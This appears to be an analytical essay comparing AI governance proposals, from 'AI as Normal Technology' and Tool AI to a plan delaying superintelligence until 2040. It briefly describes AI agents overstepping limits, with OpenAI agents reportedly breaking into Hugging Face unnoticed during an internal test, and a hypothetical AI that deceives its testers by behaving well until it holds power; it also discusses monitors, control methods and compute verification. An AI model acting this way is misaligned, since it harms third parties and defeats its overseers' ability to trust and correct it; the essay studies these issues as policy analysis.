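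Scott Alexander replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never claimed a biological limit. People have become better forecasters through data and training, and AI will improve them further, but Narayanan and Kapoor think chance sets a limit that trained teams are already close to. Chess is the difficult case for them because, as they acknowledge, a player working with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They believe few important tasks are like chess, but they have no way of counting them.

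If AI does more of the work, people will spend more of their time controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer control methods that engineers already use. Auditors can examine a system before release, monitors can call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the security rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires. They reject two simpler approaches. Trusting a system's good values leaves safety decisions to the AI. Requiring a person to approve every action loses most of the benefit of automation, and that person tends to start approving actions without checking them.

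They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of supervising AI in this way and specifying exactly what it should do. Factory work has already made a similar shift, from manual labour to monitoring machines and dealing with faults. Even long-distance truck driving involves inspections, repairs, paperwork and talking to customers, most of which will be harder to automate than motorway driving.

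Whether firms will pay for the supervision depends partly on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, and they have some support from the history of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, took the lead. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies had less reason to be careful and regulators were slow to act. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice will often be harder to trace than harm from a car crash.

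The essay also excludes military AI, so its argument does not cover Critch and Tsimerman's story about automated drone fleets. This is a large omission, because armies may have the strongest reasons to give AI power before their rivals do.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience their main defence against catastrophe, which means acting beforehand so that society can absorb a shock and limit the damage. They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences to build models or banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify.

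"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing, in which a criminal sends fake emails to steal passwords, to argue against relying on safeguards inside the model. A criminal and a marketing department could both request the same persuasive email, and the model can't distinguish between them. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack wherever the message came from. For biological weapons, the paper similarly favours putting defences where people buy materials and equipment.

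They also think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. If enforcement worked, many services would rely on the same few models, and a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would also be able to study the models.

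Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help in almost any future, including more research on AI risks, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. These are robust policies, meaning that they do acceptably well in every future considered. Other proposals, such as encouraging competition by releasing models openly, are riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course. They don't think compromise can remove the conflict, because preventing an AI takeover might require central control, while preventing abuses by powerful people requires spreading control more widely.

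"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But astronomers had years to take those measurements before the asteroid was due, and people who expect superintelligence soon doubt that safety researchers have as long.

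Narayanan and Kapoor doubt a catastrophe mainly because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they gave it a factory. This argument answers the story of an AI that takes instructions too literally, but it is weaker against Agent-4's successor in *AI 2027*, which passes its tests by behaving well until it has enough power to act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They are more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that these checks will work, and neither side can yet test its view on a system far more capable than people.

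### The name, and the missing midpoint

The word "normal" has caused much confusion. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests other names and describes the AI in question as something like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, about as safe as a person. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject humanlike pictures of AI, so the post misreads their view, which supports its claim that the name is misleading.

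In a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if it had made the contrast with superintelligence clear. Cars and social media were normal in their sense and still had effects that nobody foresaw. AI companions have already surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hasn't materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor were also puzzled that their essay became more popular after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. Their argument never required AI progress to stall, so a model's strength or weakness shouldn't change whether people accept it.

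*AI 2027* appeared two weeks before the essay, and many readers have looked for a position halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a coherent one exists, because the two works differ on what causes change. In *AI 2027*, automated research produces systems that can overcome any obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, in laws, experiments and people's habits, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Someone who averages the two and expects a transformation in 2040 hasn't explained what would cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

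They also already consider themselves moderates, since they expect AI to affect work more than most economists do. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. Declining is consistent with their position, but it gives critics fewer predictions to check.

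Their case against a midpoint is strong against simply averaging dates but weaker against treating the economy and safety separately, which the guide says a reader can coherently do. Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his position, he agrees with them that AI will change employment slowly but thinks its dangers could grow quickly. This is a middle position with a mechanism behind each half. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes another useful distinction, between the direction of AI and the speed and scale of the change. A person could agree with *AI 2027* about the direction and with Narayanan and Kapoor about the speed.

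### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The most serious problem with the comparison to electricity is that AI could shorten the slow stages of adoption as well as the fast ones. Factory owners had to work out by trial and error how to reorganise their factories around electric power. An AI agent might be able to help plan that kind of reorganisation itself, after reading a company's manuals, learning its software and starting work much as a new employee does.

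Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. Much of an organisation's knowledge isn't in its manuals, so agents would have to learn on the job, sometimes in one organisation at a time, and their mistakes would cost money. Other obstacles have little to do with knowledge. Even if an agent wrote an excellent plan for modernising air traffic control, the authorities would still have to agree to it.

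A new company, however, has no old habits to change, so its founders could build it around agents from the beginning and take customers from slower rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss something similar in their essay, "AI organizations", which are large groups of agents that an AI developer runs alongside traditional organisations instead of placing agents inside them. They list these among the practices that would make AI more dangerous. Their advice may be good, but developers can ignore it, and slow diffusion would be less likely if they did.

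Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for this view. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome obstacles in the outside world. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. Narayanan (2026) gave this exception more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July. He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes the possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it, and argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

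That is a more cautious claim than the one he and Kapoor made in 2025, when they extended their thesis to self-improving AI. It also brings the disagreement with Alexander closer to something researchers can measure. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Its subtitle describes the evidence as early and drawn from two case studies, so the evidence gives little idea of how long that limit will last. Another essay, from June, argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. That prediction needs a different kind of support, because the next model could remove the current limits on agents, so those limits can't establish what engineers will always be needed for.

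### Rare disasters

Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who want to use AI to cause harm. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, but a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) acknowledge this in their reply to Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

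Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions are burdensome and less effective than resilience. They have a reasonable case for cyberattacks, since defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Companies also survive most break-ins and can learn from them.

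Resilience works best when a society suffers many small failures and improves after each. It is least reliable when the first failure is enormous, as it might be with an engineered pandemic. Screening orders for dangerous materials would help, but the screening has to work every time. Restricting access to the most dangerous models could give society more time, even if the models eventually leaked. This argument for restriction is stronger than the essay suggests, but it applies to only a few capabilities and wouldn't justify licensing AI in general.

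The July break-in at Hugging Face raises a different difficulty. The guide places AI's risks at the stage when companies deploy it, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test. *At a glance*, whose entries run to August 2026, lists no essay with a title about the incident. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that limiting access and watching for intruders are defences they recommend.

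They are less confident that governments will pay for such defences. Their May 2026 essay says that resilience requires ordinary policymaking to improve, and it blames a rigid, slow-moving American federal government for making extraordinary measures look attractive. They expect the restrictions they oppose to be imposed eventually by politicians who don't invest in resilience now.

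## Proposals to build AI tools and stop short of general superhuman AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI largely because laws, habits and institutions change slowly, but Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), expects people to lose control within years unless governments step in. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, though he wrote the essay in his own name. He accepts most of the case for expecting superintelligence soon. But he calls its supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate", and thinks governments can stop the race to build it if they want to.

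He wants them to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, general and autonomous, and to encourage Tool AI instead. His definition of "full AGI" is much stricter than the usual definition of AGI. It requires a system to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts, which no single person can do. He thinks AI that competes with ordinary people already exists and that society can probably live with it.

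Aguirre doesn't think solving alignment would remove the need to stop. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligent system to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern wouldn't be running it. He supports this with Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which he paraphrases as requiring a controller to have as many knobs as the system has degrees of freedom. That paraphrase is too strong, because a controller only needs to handle disturbances to whatever it is meant to keep steady. A person can shut down a power station without understanding most of it. Aguirre concedes that the formal results fall short of mathematical proof. His comparison works better as an argument against steering a superintelligence in detail than against holding it to a few firm limits.

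### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre sees the danger in AI systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once, and he would allow systems that are strong in only one or two. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complicated actions in the world with little supervision. It is strong in generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, and a general system has to match them across many tasks. People combine all three properties, so a machine that did too could replace them altogether.

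AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence. It outperforms people at its task, can do nothing else, and takes no action. By Aguirre's definitions, a self-driving car that drives as well as an expert is strong in both autonomy and intelligence. Because it lacks generality, he would leave it under the regulation that already applies to such cars and add no extra liability.

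OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is hard to classify. Aguirre lists it as strong in intelligence, and it is general in the same way as other language models. Whether it is autonomous depends on the software around it, because his definition includes any system that someone can "easily" make autonomous. It is arguably a tool when it has only a chat window, but it may be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence if a programmer connects it to a browser and lets it run for hours.

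The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 probably meet all three conditions, since they came from general-purpose models, hacked competently and worked without anyone noticing. So at least one company has already built the kind of system Aguirre wanted governments to restrict most tightly, and his proposal now has to cover existing systems as well as future ones.

A system can also be dangerous with only one or two of these properties. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and took no actions. A criminal who wants to make a virus can use the system's expertise and carry out the steps himself.

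### Limits on computing power

As an outer limit, Aguirre's plan would cap computation, measured in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). Governments would prohibit any model trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is about 50 times his estimate for GPT-4 and more than any company had used when he wrote in March 2025. They would also prohibit running any system faster than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. Companies would have to report any model that reached 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second when running.

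The speed limit would restrict some kinds of system more than others. By Aguirre's estimates, the original GPT-4 needed a few times 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to produce text at the pace of human thought, so the limit would let it run tens of thousands of times faster than a person thinks. But o3 worked through many lines of reasoning before it answered, and on one set of puzzles it needed around 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second to keep up with a competent person, so the limit would have held it to roughly human speed. As reasoning comes to require less compute, the same limit will permit much faster thinking.

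Aguirre's counting rules would prevent a company from training an enormous model, using it to teach a small one, and reporting only the small one's training. He would count all the computation that could have affected an answer, including the larger model's training and the preparation of its data. He would exempt trial models that people examine and discard. This exemption is convenient for honest researchers, but a company could also use it to train many expensive candidates and report only the one it keeps.

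### Safety tiers and liability

For systems below the caps, Aguirre proposes risk tiers. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. The developer has to make this argument, and an outside body has to accept it.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
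| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, a kill switch nobody can remove, and proof against misuse, among other requirements |
| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

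The table is less absolute than the essay's title, because it prohibits only systems above the caps. A developer could legally build AGI in tier RT-3 by guaranteeing its safety, but the rule is effectively a ban until someone knows how to do that.

New regulators take years to set up. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Aguirre doubts there is that much time, so he wants legislators to change liability rules first. Someone harmed by a product often has to show that the maker was at fault. Under strict liability, the maker pays even if it was careful, as do people who keep explosives or wild animals. Aguirre would apply this rule to AI that is strong in all three properties. He would also make liability "joint and several", which lets a victim claim full damages from any of the companies involved and leaves the companies to divide the bill.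 Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Companies would then have a financial reason to limit their products in one of these ways. Strict liability still requires the victim to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is hard when the harm is a slow change in public debate. It also can't make a company pay more than it is worth. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters and wants it mainly until regulation arrives.

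### What the tools would do

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people would give up surprisingly little by forgoing general superhuman AI. Physicists, biologists and chemists already work on problems in physics and medicine, so he would give them better tools instead of replacing them with "a million digital geniuses". Some of the most useful AI is narrow, including programs for speech, images and scientific prediction.

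Aguirre also proposes AI tools for public life. One would let a resident "talk to a city" by combining the views and experiences of millions of people. Others could trace a claim in the news back to the original data, or mediate disputes between groups that distrust each other. Each person might also have an assistant with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put that person's interests ahead of its supplier's. Aguirre says current AI could already mediate such disputes, but he doesn't expect the market to produce these tools by itself.

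Aguirre counts a system as a tool only if it keeps people deeply involved in its important decisions. If it acts on its own at all, its maker has to guarantee the limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a number for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical industries. He hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that, for instance, a person can always switch a system off. Today they can prove only simple properties of short programs. He also suggests building powerful systems from parts that are each well short of AGI, connected by ordinary software that people can inspect.

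Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society could manage all this. Criminals could use AI tools to design chemical weapons, and software that impersonates people could flood public discussion. Many workers would still lose their jobs, and advertisers would have AI that tailors persuasion to each person. Aguirre thinks decent institutions could handle tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but he doesn't claim they could handle stronger ones.

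Aguirre would address the weapons problem by stopping companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify, since users can remove the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor want more open models, partly so that a few companies don't control AI. Aguirre shares their worry about concentrated power but doubts that open models would solve it, noting that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He prefers public or non-profit developers, payment for the people whose data trains the models, and public funds that own shares in AI companies.

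### AI Pathways

Aguirre's essay is mostly about what to prohibit. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, tried to describe the world people might get in return for such limits. Its *AI Pathways* (August 2025) consists of two scenarios that run to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, drafted both scenarios, and revised them using the experts' comments. The institute presents the scenarios as starting points for critique and does not predict or endorse either.

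In the Tool AI scenario, developers focus on advanced systems that assist people and have little freedom to act alone. The scenario explores whether such systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Some people would still lose wages to automation, so national and regional funds buy shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay every citizen a dividend. Poverty is still expected to remain a problem under this policy, called "universal basic capital". Erkers discussed the main tension, between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025).

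The other scenario builds on d/acc, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The name refers to accelerating defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of others. A vaccine is defensive because it protects people without giving them much power to hurt anyone, and a solar panel is decentralised because a household can own one. Buterin also contributed to the Foresight Institute's scenario, in which communities build much of the new technology themselves.

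Electricity is the most concrete part. Neighbourhoods have their own solar panels and batteries, connected to the national grid, and earn money by helping to balance it. When the grid fails, they disconnect and run on their own power. AI predicts demand and moves power between the grid, shared batteries and parked electric cars. Local farms in containers and seed co-operatives provide a minimum supply of food alongside large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, where people bet on whether a finding will hold up, so no single institution controls their work.

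Projects in the scenario succeed by selling services to the grid rather than trying to leave it. That requires equipment to get cheaper and electricity markets to pay for what small producers offer. The scenario also describes the risk of "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can run for days on their own power while poor ones lose electricity.

A reader who commented on the launch post doubted several of these details, arguing that batteries are far too expensive to store days' worth of power, that container farms under artificial light waste energy, and that most scientists would rather specialise. Most of these objections concern the economics of energy and food, which better AI might not change much. They suggest that d/acc depends on a set of technologies all becoming cheap at about the same time, whereas Tool AI could start with software people already have.

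Life in a hypothetical town would feel different under the two futures. Under Tool AI, the school uses a licensed tutoring program, and the teacher decides what to do with its reports. The clinic runs a certified diagnostic program, and the council uses software to summarise 4,000 objections to a bypass before councillors vote. Under d/acc, the school runs an open model on its own machines, so the pupils' data never leaves the building. The clinic can test for a new virus without sending samples to the capital, and residents use shared software to work out a compromise on the bypass before the council meets. If the tutoring program starts giving bad advice, the town can call an inspector under Tool AI, while under d/acc it can fix the program itself if somebody there knows how.

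The two approaches also conflict. Tool AI requires an authority that can keep dangerous models out of circulation, while supporters of d/acc distrust authorities with that much power. A society could combine the approaches by restricting a few of the most capable systems and decentralising everything else, but it would still have to decide who chooses which systems to restrict.

*AI Pathways* reports that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This is weak evidence of wider support, because the authors chose interviewees to help them describe promising futures. The reader who commented on the launch post had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which one of 39 respondents voted to ban AI agents. That question implied a permanent ban, which may partly explain the difference. The project also isn't independent of *Keep the Future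 Human*, because Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI scenario and his institute features the Foresight Institute's work on its web page *Envisioning positive futures with technology*.

### Humanist superintelligence and AI for workers

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that outperform people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or the search for clean energy, but stay within limits and under human control. Much of this would pass Aguirre's test, because a program that only diagnoses disease is narrow, and not superintelligence in the usual sense, however good it is.

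Suleyman's plan differs from Tool AI mainly in who sets the limits. Aguirre wants laws that bind every company, while Microsoft would set its own limits and could later drop them. At the time, Microsoft also owned a large stake in OpenAI, which was trying to build general superhuman AI.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are more concerned with wages than with losing control of AI. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they argue that companies can design AI to replace workers or to extend what they can do, for example by giving a nurse the information to make decisions that used to require a doctor. They think companies choose replacement too often, partly because the American tax system makes equipment cheaper than labour.

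Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson can reach the opposite conclusion from Aguirre about the same AI system. They would count a translation program that never acts on its own but puts thousands of translators out of work as the wrong sort of AI, while by Aguirre's standard it is a good tool. They might welcome a highly autonomous agent that made electricians more productive, but Aguirre would want to regulate it strictly if it were also general and expert.

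### Whether tools would stay tools

A programmer can turn a language model that only answers questions into an agent by writing a loop that sends each answer to other software as an instruction and returns the result to the model as the next question. This takes far less skill and money than training the model. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and that pushing hard on generality, capability or autonomy tends to raise the other two.

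He suggests deliberately training models to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction might work while the developer keeps the model on its own computers and watches how people use it, but would not last long in a model that anyone can download and retrain. An oracle that refuses to plan a fraud may also answer twenty harmless-looking questions whose answers together make up the plan.

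An AI system can take over decisions even if it stays passive. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI keeps giving good advice until all she does is click "yes, go ahead". He uses the example to warn against AGI, but a sufficiently good tool could reduce her role in the same way.

Buyers also have reason to prefer agents to tools. An agent that handles a user's emails saves an afternoon, while a tool that drafts replies saves a few minutes. Aguirre recognises how large this incentive is, since he thinks companies are automating labour to capture a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output. He also says that large majorities of the public want slower, more careful development. But someone who favours limits in a poll may still buy the more autonomous product because her competitors have it.

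He replies that liability would make autonomy more expensive, so companies would make money by selling tools instead. That could shift the market for assistants and office software, but it is less likely to deter an army, or a company that expects to become enormously powerful before any court rules. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode released in May 2026, he describes superintelligence as the latest of several commercial races, after those for people's attention, their emotional attachment and their jobs. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would not stop the other three.

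A national ban also gives companies a reason to move abroad. Aguirre therefore says at least the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, that they don't want superintelligence. He concedes the world has a poor record of preventing major powers from developing technology they badly want. He is more hopeful that they will choose restraint, as armies have apparently done with cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. But armies gave up very little by forgoing such soldiers, whereas many officials believe that advanced AI could decide a war.

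The concentrated supply of advanced chips makes enforcement more feasible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Manufacturers could build chips that report their use or stop working without permission, but an agreement would still need a way to verify compliance. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would pause first and could resume if other countries refused to follow, so one determined holdout might end the arrangement.

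Computing power is an imperfect measure of what a system can do. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for the most capable systems fell at that rate, developers could match a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after five years, a nearly 100-fold reduction. The cap would have to fall to half the computation used to train GPT-4 just to keep the permitted level of capability the same. By then many more organisations could afford to exceed it, and inspectors would have to monitor far smaller groups of chips.

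Aguirre acknowledges this and says governments would have to keep lowering the caps or replace them with direct tests of capability. The caps might still delay general superhuman AI by several years. They can't keep AI limited to tools for generations, but that matters less to supporters who see the tool-only period as temporary.

Several of these proposals leave open the possibility of building AGI later. Replying to comments on the launch post, a member of the *AI Pathways* team said that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that preserves "option value", since humanity could still build AGI later and would be better prepared for it. Aguirre, who also leaves that option open, argues that if people wait and AGI turns out to be safe, almost everyone still gets the benefits, whereas a fatal mistake can't be undone. Leaving AGI possible answers the objection that Tool AI would lead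 to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe.

"Almost everyone" leaves out the people who would die while waiting, and Aguirre accepts that slower cures are a real drawback. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would mean that about 600 million people die who could have been saved, or about 7.5% of a world population of 8 billion. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept that delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should reject it, unless they also give weight to future generations or to the other harms Aguirre fears.

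The calculation assumes that people use the time well and can keep the option open. AI tools would help people use the time well, since AI that writes mathematical proofs might produce the safety guarantees that AGI now lacks. But the tools would make it harder to keep the option open, because scientists would also use them to design faster chips and cheaper training methods.

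## A proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040* gives the most detailed account of how governments might keep that option open and eventually use it. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published it on 9 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the non-profit. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, and companies build superintelligence in 2040. They would otherwise have built it in 2030, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

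The team calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. But it does expect that if governments carried out the whole plan, the results would be roughly those the scenario describes. Critics can therefore doubt that governments would adopt Plan A, or accept that they might but doubt that it would work.

The team gave the American government unusual foresight and had it make only good choices. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that every other government behaves as it normally would, and tries to thwart the United States when that suits it. Alexander isn't an outside reviewer, because he wrote some of Plan A's text, though less than he did for *AI 2027*.

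### From 2029 to 2040

The story begins with companies racing, much as in *AI 2027*. During the 2028 election campaign, both presidential candidates face constant questions about AI. Officials in Washington think the technology is getting out of control, but they expect China to keep developing it if the United States slows down alone. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China accepts in 2029.

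The first agreement is a stopgap. Under it, each country declares its data centres and companies everywhere stop training new models, according to *Executive summary*, a blogger's outline of the plan. Companies can keep running their existing models.

Under the plan, training resumes in January 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, writes in a follow-up post, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), that this date assumes the countries quickly become confident that nobody can steal a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused for longer. But Larsen concedes that the plan does depend on the countries eventually agreeing about whether anyone can steal the weights.

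From then on, companies have to publish their AI research. The team calls this "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the "beating heart" of the plan, because governments use the published research to decide what to regulate. Companies may investigate any new algorithm, but the participating countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Publication also removes much of the reason to race, since a company gains little from a discovery its rivals can copy the following week. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the countries let capability rise in steps.

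In Plan A, AI matches the top human experts by the mid-2030s, and the countries hold it there for about five years. Researchers use the time to work on alignment with the help of expert-level AI, while governments try to spread power widely enough that nobody can seize control when the pause ends. In 2040 governments let companies develop AI beyond expert level. This intermediate future is meant to be temporary, and it shares the reasoning behind treating Tool AI as a temporary stage. However, Plan A permits much more than Aguirre would, including AI as good as the best people at nearly everything.

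### Checking for cheating

The United States and China don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. The two governments begin by tracking new chips. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to a licensed buyer.

Finding the existing chips is harder. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and customer records lead to many of the others. Alexander reports the team's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can visit. The equipment for monitoring what the chips are doing isn't ready. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

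A government could use the missing 1.5% of its chips to train dangerous AI in secret, but the team calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, the explosion would go about six times slower (80% confidence interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same ratio held for larger cuts, a country with 1.5% of its chips would go about 26 times slower, or about 10 times slower at the low end of the interval. Work that takes one year in an open race could then take one or more decades.

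That extrapolation is rough, and a secret project would save time by using everything other researchers published. But a reply to a sceptic in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that the project would have trouble using the permitted expert-level AI systems that would help everyone else with their research. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan and remain very uncertain.

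To deter countries from openly breaking the agreement, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps the means to destroy the other's AI data centres. If China expelled the inspectors and began to race, the United States could destroy the chips China was using, and China could do the same if the United States broke the agreement. The idea comes from nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a similar arrangement, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI, but Plan A makes the threat part of an agreement.

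The hidden chips are a problem here too. They matter little while they are only 1.5% of the total, but if both sides destroyed each other's data centres, a government with a secret reserve might own most of the chips that were left. The threat also becomes harder to believe as AI spreads. By the mid-2030s AI does most of the work in both countries, so a strike on data centres could stop hospitals and food deliveries, and the victim would still have nuclear weapons. Governments would therefore have good reason to avoid either provoking or carrying out such a strike.

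### Work and income during the delay

This slowdown would hardly feel slow to the people living through it. Only 8% of Americans would do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. About 60% of American adults have jobs now.

In the team's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote in the scenario that a reader quoted in reply to Kokotajlo and colleagues. That is an average of about 70% a year, which doubles the economy every 16 months. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person per year, so a 200-fold increase would bring it to about $2.8 million. Summaries differ on the early years. Rodriguez and Cox report growth of about 85% by 2032 or 2033, while Windfall Trust's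 *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, gives 50% for 2032. No large economy has sustained even 15% growth for long.

Growth would be faster still if governments didn't limit the number of robots and chips. Companies need permits for both, and the permitted totals can rise about fourfold a year. For 2032, the US limit is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, AI chips Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, quotes these limits and a price of about $200,000 for each robot permit.

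The blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction the permits and use the money to pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend". If the American government sold a permit for each of those 80 million robots at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. A hypothetical accountant who loses her job in 2032 could live on her dividend and get richer every year without working again. She might spend more time with her children, or badly miss being good at something other people needed.

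Money alone may not make people welcome this future. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want companies to build AI that makes workers more valuable, and Plan A gives up that goal for most people within ten years. The accountant would also lose her power to strike or resign, so she would depend on the government to keep paying her. In reply, the team points to the dividend and to what they expect without limits on robots and AI, which is the same change coming faster, with a handful of people in control. That is a good reason to prefer Plan A to the race they expect, but it won't persuade someone who thinks most jobs would survive if neither happened.

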